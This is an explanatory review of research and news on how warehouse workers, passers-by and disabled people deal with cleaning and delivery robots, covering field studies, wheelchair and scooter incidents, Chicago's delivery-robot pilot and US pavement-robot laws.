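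### What warehouse workers asked for

*But Where Are You Going?!*, by Fraune and Knepper, brings together five studies of what warehouse workers want from robots that carry goods through the same aisles. The workers had spent months or years near robots. Fraune and Knepper did the research at Amazon, which was developing the robots, while Fraune was a visiting academic there and Knepper was an employee.

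| Study | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Focus groups | 24 workers | Discussed how people pass each other and what they wanted from a robot 1.8 m tall |
| Observation | One of the researchers | Worked a shift moving carts, with no robots present |
| Turn signals | 16 people | Walked behind and towards a robot that signalled with lights |
| Walk-through | 8 workers, 3 general managers | Workers walked among low, cart-carrying Proteus robots, and managers discussed them |
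| Acting out | 20 workers and managers | Played the parts of robots and people |

Workers most wanted robots to move predictably, in straight lines and without jerks or sudden reversals. In the study of turn signals, people commented on the robot's movement twice as often as on safety, although the researchers had asked them mainly about its lights. Workers also wanted to know where a robot was going, and one suggested a sign on its back showing its destination. They wanted robots to slow down or stop at blind corners, and some wanted them to make a sound, because a worker with a heavy cart cannot stop quickly.

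The focus groups wanted robots to stay 3 to 4.6 m away, especially when the robots were moving fast, while the figure across the studies was about 1.8 to 3 m. The separation formula ensures that a robot arm has stopped by the time a person reaches it, but it does not give a person pushing a loaded cart enough room to stop too, which helps explain why the focus groups asked for so much room.

But workers could not have had that distance everywhere. In the warehouse where the researcher worked a shift, most walkways were only 1.2 to 1.8 m wide, and a full cart nearly filled them. A robot required to stay even 1.8 m from people could not pass anyone in them. Workers chose quieter routes and sometimes made a U-turn to avoid meeting someone. When two workers met, whoever could move more easily made way, so someone with empty hands stepped aside for a cart. Robots could avoid many close passes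 by following both practices.

The workers' wishes also conflict with each other. They wanted robots to behave the same way every time, even around someone in a hurry, but also to give priority to people with heavy loads, a poor view or limited mobility. A robot could do both if it followed a fixed rule that everyone knew, such as always pulling over for a loaded cart. It would be much harder to predict if it judged each person's needs case by case.

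Safety systems can make robots unpredictable. When one detects a hazard, it usually triggers an emergency stop that overrides any movement engineers had planned for people's comfort. Shiny floors sometimes caused unnecessary stops because the robots mistook reflections for objects. Better sensors would prevent these stops, improving both production and comfort. Not everyone disliked the stops. One person took an abrupt stop as a sign of good brakes and said, "I think it could stop for a person." This person felt the robot was safe without knowing whether it could detect people.

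At first, most participants who acted out encounters assumed that the robots were simple machines, and were content to walk around them as long as they were predictable. They asked for the right of way only after the researchers suggested that robots might become smarter. What people will accept from a robot evidently depends on what they think it can do. Amazon could use the first answer to justify not developing robots that give way to people, but the second is a better guide to what workers would choose.

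Amazon's involvement gave the researchers access to real workers and robots, but workers may have been careful about what they said because they were talking to their employer's researchers about machines their employer wanted to use. Participation was voluntary and paid as normal work, and the researchers promised anonymity. The researchers asked how robots should move and communicate, not whether they should share the aisles with workers at all. One researcher sorted all the comments into themes and no one else checked the sorting. Nobody had yet tested the recommendations on a robot.

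Warehouse workers and hospital staff who work around courier robots cannot walk away from an annoying robot as a laboratory volunteer can. Fraune and Knepper acknowledge that managers may keep robots that workers dislike if they think the robots raise productivity. They recommend training people to understand the robots for now, until the robots move better. Training is cheap and workers asked for it, but it leaves them to do most of the adapting.

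## Cleaning and delivery robots in stations, airports and streets

Stations and cities cannot train everyone who passes through to understand the robots there, the way a warehouse can train its workers. Most passersby encounter a robot for only a few seconds. They did not order it and may never have seen one before. Because they are not recruited participants, researchers have mostly studied them by filming the robots at work.

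### A station and an underpass

Babel, Kraus and Baumann, the Ulm psychologists who compared ways for a cleaning robot to ask people to move, also studied a real cleaning robot in a German railway station. For *Findings From A Qualitative Field Study with An Autonomous Robot in Public* (2022), they observed 344 passers-by, conducted 54 interviews and collected 32 questionnaires. Most passers-by noticed the robot, about a third ignored it, and one in four changed speed or direction to avoid it. The robot lost time when people blocked its path, and some people tested how it would react.

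In August 2023, members of the same group filmed two cleaning robots for two days in an underpass in Ulm. One, a sweeper, was 1.5 m tall, and the other was about 1 m tall. Each robot drove in circles part of the time and otherwise in an off-set rectangular pattern with more frequent and tighter turns. Raab, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Pedestrian Behavior Around Autonomous Cleaning Robots in Public Spaces*, coded how 498 pedestrians reacted in two hours of the video. Signs announced the filming, but the pedestrians had not volunteered or received instructions.

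Of the pedestrians, 55 per cent changed direction. With the sweeper, 64 per cent did so, compared with 48 per cent for the smaller robot. The paper reports that the sweeper raised the odds of a change by a factor of 1.2, but its counts give about 1.9. When the robot moved in a rectangular pattern, 61 per cent of people changed direction, compared with 48 per cent when it moved in circles. Nearly all of the 273 people who changed direction did so early, with only 13 turning within 1.2 m of the robot.

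These figures measure inconvenience better than discomfort. The sweeper and the rectangular pattern both took up more of the floor, so more people had to go round, whatever they thought of the robot. Raab and colleagues suggest using smaller robots and circular routes, and running the robots at quieter times, such as at night. Changing the route is easy to try, but a robot that drives in circles will probably miss the corners, so someone else will have to clean them.

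The 38 people who looked at their phones did not react significantly differently from the rest. This is weak evidence that phones make no difference, because the two people who coded the video hardly agreed on who was distracted (0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and did little better on who had changed direction (0.29). Random coding errors tend to hide differences rather than create them, so the difference between the two robots is more believable than the lack of one between phone users and everyone else.

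The share of people who avoided the robots was more than twice as high in the underpass as in the station. Raab and colleagues suggest that the underpass gave people more room to swerve. They also counted small changes of direction that another researcher might have classed as ignoring the robot. The share of people who notice a robot also varies widely. In the underpass, 91 per cent of people looked at the robot, whereas in the field study *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) most passers-by walked past a street robot without noticing it until the researchers added a sound.

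### Queues, bags and doors at an airport

In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) looked for what robots get wrong, which a count of the people who swerve does not show. They used six hours of video from a large European airport, where staff clean the floors with one chest-high and one hip-high robot. They picked out 40 episodes and analysed 22 short clips moment by moment.

| Place | What the robot did | What people did |
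|---|---|---|
| Gate | Was still cleaning when passengers came off a plane, and got stuck among them | Walked round it until a supervisor drove it away |
| Hall | Stopped in the path of a couple and of a mother and child, then set off as they went round it | The mother pulled the child along to get past in time |
| Café queue | Headed for the gap between the first two people, stopped, then went round | Moved apart to let it through, then one had to move again |
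| Outside the toilets | Drove between two travellers and their bags | Grabbed the bags and stepped back |
| Toilet door | Stopped in front of it | Squeezed past |

In the hall, the robot would probably have been out of the way in time if it had kept going. By stopping, it left people to guess whether it was letting them pass. Viewers in Hetherington's doorway experiment were also least confident about a robot that simply stopped. The walkers decided to go round, and the robot then moved into the new path of the mother and child. When people step aside, they show others where they are going and expect them to adjust in turn. The robot avoided hitting anyone but did not adjust to the walkers' change of path.

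At the café and outside the toilets, the robot did not recognise which people and things belonged together. People avoid walking through a gap in a queue, even if it is wide enough, because doing so disturbs the order of service. This gap also led only to the counter. A larger minimum distance from people might have kept the robot out of the queue, but it would not have kept the robot away from the toilet door, because the floor there was empty for a few seconds at a time.

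A vision-language model like the one in Fang's robot might recognise a queue, but the problems at the gate and the toilets have simpler remedies. Staff can schedule the robots around flight arrivals and mark the floor outside a toilet as a no-stopping area. The cleaners already preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter.

Brown and colleagues chose clips that showed the robots' difficulties, so the study cannot show how often such problems occur. The robots mostly avoided collisions, the delays were short, and the airport considered the machines a success. The study also did not compare the robots with a person driving a cleaning machine through the same crowd. A driver would get in the way too, but would see the queue and could apologise.

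Brown and colleagues nevertheless argue that robots like these are not good enough, because small frustrations add up and would add up faster with more robots. The airport also depended on work passengers did not see. Cleaners took the robots to each area, watched over them, rescued them and sometimes cleaned the same floor again. The robots saved the cleaners some time, but looking after them became part of the job.

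### How passers-by get a delivery robot through

A delivery robot has to reach an address, so one blocked pavement can hold up the whole trip, whereas a cleaning robot can leave a crowded corner for later. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) examined how delivery robots get past people and obstacles. They followed Starship's robots, which are knee-high, have six wheels and weigh about 35 kg, and filmed about 12 hours of video over three days in the English towns of Milton Keynes and Northampton. They placed some of the orders themselves to follow a delivery from the shop to the customer. Pelikan also spent a week observing the robots in Tallinn, Estonia.

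Ordinary street objects often stopped the robots. Scaffolding held one up for a minute, and wheeled bins put out for collection caused repeated stops of 30 seconds to over a minute. People were more helpful than bins because they could see the robot coming and make room:

- A window cleaner stopped work and cleared a space for it to pass.
- A restaurant worker pulled a trolley out of its way, in several stages as it turned, and waited to put down a traffic cone until it had gone.
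- Two people walking side by side went into single file and squeezed past a lamp post.
- Someone caught between a robot and a lamp post twisted sideways and lifted their bag.
- A passer-by broke off their own journey to press the button at a pedestrian crossing where a robot was waiting.

Pelikan and colleagues call this "accommodation work". Most of it takes a second or two, and people do it without comment, much as they make room for each other. Researchers who look only for people rescuing or attacking robots can easily miss it, though both do happen. In the English towns, one pedestrian grabbed and pulled a robot's antenna, and children blocked another robot while they inspected it. Brown and colleagues cite a study from Tallinn in which passers-by freed robots stuck in snow. The Tallinn researchers link this help to the robots' cute appearance.

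Making room for a robot doesn't show that people approve of it. Pelikan and colleagues filmed a window cleaner who cleared a space for a robot, which slowed down instead of hurrying through as a person would have done. The cleaner said "hurry up" and gave it a small kick. The robot's sensors might have recorded an easy pass. In another recording, a robot braked hard at some markings on the ground and the person behind it nearly tripped. The braking was meant to avoid a collision but almost caused one, because there was no visible obstacle and the person could not have seen the stop coming.

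The customer sees none of this, because until the robot arrives it is only a dot on a phone. The company can count a completed delivery without knowing how many people stepped aside. Suppose 50 people each lose one second to a robot that saves its customer a 15-minute walk. By Wang's measure, which adds up everyone's time, this is a large net saving. But the people who stepped aside don't share in it. If some of them are making room for the customer's sake, as they might for a human courier, they get less in return, because a courier can wait for someone with a pushchair. Pelikan and colleagues think designers should aim for the same give and take between robots and pedestrians.

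Pelikan and colleagues did not count how often people made way for the robot. People may also be more considerate towards a robot when researchers are walking behind it and filming than when it is alone, and the window cleaner's remarks may have been partly meant for the person with the camera. The study still shows that a robot described as autonomous can depend on the people around it throughout a delivery.

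### People who cannot easily step aside

Some people cannot step off a kerb, turn sideways or regain their balance, and the field studies provide little information about them. Raab's coders recorded people's apparent age and gender, but not whether they used a wheelchair, a cane or a walking frame. Most public information about disabled pedestrians and delivery robots comes from individual incidents.

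In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a powered wheelchair, was crossing a busy road near the campus. A Starship robot was standing still on the kerb ramp at the far side, the slope that wheelchairs use to get from the road to the pavement. The lights were changing, so Ackerman drove up the kerb beside the ramp, which caused a painful jolt and could have left the chair stuck halfway. Ackerman's CityLab essay, *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot*, described the incident, and the university suspended its robot trial.

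The encounter would have looked harmless by most of the measures in social navigation research. The robot did not touch Ackerman, and there was perhaps no intrusion into personal space until Ackerman had to approach the robot to escape the traffic. Someone on foot could have walked round it without slowing down.

On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a therapist with cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a delivery robot run by Serve Robotics repeatedly swerved into his path, then braked suddenly, and the two collided. Chaney filmed it, and the video had more than 26 million views in under two weeks, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). Serve was heavily criticized, but Chaney also received hateful messages.

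Chaney and Serve disagree about how the encounter ended. Chaney said that the scooter hit the back of the robot "and then it backed into me" (Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*). Serve denies that the robot reversed and says it came to a full stop "after attempting to cede the right of way" (Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025)). According to a news summary, Particle.news' *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*, Serve attributed the stop to an error in predicting what Chaney would do, and promised technical improvements and an Accessibility Council to hear from disabled people.

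Stopping is a safe default for a robot only if the people nearby can also stop or go around it. Even if Serve is right about the reversing, its robot became an obstacle by trying to give way. The robots in the airport hall and in England were not giving way to anyone, but they also got in people's way by stopping. The pedestrian in England who nearly tripped could throw out an arm and stop within a step. A scooter cannot sidestep and needs more room to stop, and Chaney said that someone on crutches could have fallen.

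Robots and wheelchairs also compete for the same parts of the street, because both run on wheels. Zach Rash, chief executive of the delivery company Coco, told Fortune (2026) that one of the first things the company had to build was a set of directions for robots, separate from those for cars or pedestrians. In Venice Beach, California, some pavements have 14-inch kerbs and no ramps, so wheels cannot reach some stretches. Rash says the robots' routes are probably the best way for most people to walk through the city, and that blind people and wheelchair users are "rolling the dice" if they take the straightest path.

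Such maps could be useful, but if the best route for a robot is also the best route for a wheelchair, every robot the company adds will be on that route. If the usable path is 1.2 m wide, a robot 60 cm wide and a wheelchair 70 cm wide cannot pass each other, and the wheelchair user has to turn back if the robot stops. A person on foot needs only about 50 cm, so they may never notice the problem.

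### Chicago's pilot

In Chicago, complaints about individual encounters with delivery robots turned into a political conflict. The city council approved a pilot programme in 2022. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, Coco's robots appeared in late 2024 and Serve launched 50 more in September 2025, bringing the total to about 100.

Josh Robertson, who started a petition against the programme, told WBEZ Chicago (2026) that the first robot "felt futuristic", but that the amusement wore off the first time the family had to step out of a robot's way. By February 2026, more than 3,600 people had signed the petition, *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots*. They are asking the city to pause the programme until it publishes findings on safety and on compliance with the Americans with Disabilities Act, the main federal law on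 disability rights.

Daniel La Spata, who represents the city's 1st Ward, then refused to let the robots expand there after a community meeting and a survey (Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026)). Nearly 83 per cent of about 500 responses strongly opposed expansion, according to Briefly's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*. People who dislike the robots were probably more likely to answer, so the figure does not show what the whole ward thinks. Still, several hundred people objected, which would be hard to guess from watching pedestrians quietly step aside.

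In March 2026, a Serve robot drove into a glass bus shelter and scattered broken glass across the pavement. Serve said that all three of the robot's sensor systems had missed the glass, and it changed how its robots operate near shelters (AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics delivery robot*). A Coco robot hit another shelter soon afterwards. Coco told Government Technology that it was investigating and that this was its first such collision in more than a million miles of deliveries. In September, a runner filmed several Coco robots blocking a pavement (ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026).

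Coco's million miles give some indication of how rarely its robots hit buildings, but they don't measure how often the robots get in somebody's way. CBS News reports that the city's permit requires companies to report injuries, but an incident like Ackerman's, in which a wheelchair user escapes with a painful jolt, might never appear in those reports. Chicago has since added delivery robots to the complaint categories on its 311 line for city services. That will catch more incidents, but only from people who know about the line and have time to call. The city could get a better count from the robots' cameras if it required companies to report every time a robot stood still for more than, say, ten seconds with a person waiting in front of it.

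### What the law settles

American states that allow delivery robots on pavements generally require them to give way to pedestrians. Florida's statute, section 316.2071, gives a delivery robot the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that it "must yield the right-of-way to pedestrians" and must not "unreasonably interfere with pedestrians or traffic". Under such a law, pedestrians don't have to make way for a moving robot, even if its delivery is late, so the people who make room in Pelikan's videos would be doing so by choice.

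The statute is much less clear about a robot that has stopped on the only kerb ramp, because its wording supports two readings. A right of way decides who goes first, and a stationary robot is not moving ahead of anyone. Its operator could therefore argue, as Serve did about West Hollywood, that the robot yielded by stopping. A wheelchair user could reply that the robot has not yielded the ramp while it is still standing on it.

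The ban on unreasonable interference fits the situation better, but it sets no limit on how long a robot may block someone's way. A robot that blocks a ramp for ten seconds may barely inconvenience someone on the pavement but endanger someone still in the road when the lights change. The rule also doesn't specify whether the robot must back up or what the person may do in the meantime. Florida requires a plate with the operator's contact details, which would help Ackerman complain afterwards but would not help Ackerman leave the road safely at the time.

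Requiring a stopped robot to move at once would be risky, because it may have stopped when its software could not tell what the people around it were doing. A better rule would bar robots from entering a kerb ramp or narrow stretch of pavement until their exit is clear, as many places require of drivers at marked junctions. Engineers could build this into the planner as a hard constraint that lets the robot cross such places but never wait in them. The robot would sometimes have to wait farther back and miss a gap in the traffic, which would delay the delivery rather than pedestrians.

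Weight limits matter partly because no planning rule can prevent breakdowns. A passer-by can drag a broken-down 35 kg robot off a ramp, though a wheelchair user probably cannot. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows robots of up to 550 pounds (about 250 kg) without cargo, which is too heavy to move by hand. It also lets them travel at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas, while Florida's limit is 10 mph. Both limits are far above the speeds at which researchers have tested comfort. Jafari's participants were already less comfortable at 2.8 m/s (about 6 mph) than at half that speed. Serve and Coco told CBS News that their robots in Chicago cannot exceed 5 mph and slow down near pedestrians.

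Cities and counties can add their own rules where state law lets them. In November 2026, Miami-Dade County in Florida was considering limits on delivery robots' speed, idling and areas of operation (Cabrera, 2026, *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County*). An idling rule could supply the time limit that the state's statute lacks, especially if it were strictest at ramps and crossings. Chicago's pilot will lapse after May 2027 unless the council acts, and until then La Spata's ward keeps its existing limited service. Toronto's council voted in December 2021 to keep delivery robots off pavements after its accessibility advisers raised concerns.

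The law can apply more directly to a person who blocks a robot than to a company whose robot blocks a person. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in October 2026 police arrested a retired professor who had blocked a delivery robot to protest against the fleet in the neighbourhood. She blocked it deliberately and was present, so police could arrest her. A robot that blocks a ramp has no intent, and its operator may be miles away and unaware of the problem, so a rule against deliberate obstruction will seldom apply to the company. A fixed penalty for each blocked ramp would apply, because nobody would have to prove intent.

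Some cities want to give pedestrians something in return for sharing the pavement. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) describes plans to use the robots' data and revenue to make pavements more accessible. The companies would be paying for space that pedestrians now make for them by stepping aside. Wider pavements and more ramps would also remove some of the places where a single stopped robot can trap someone. But they take years to build, and if a city let the robots in first, wheelchair users would still risk being trapped until the work was done.
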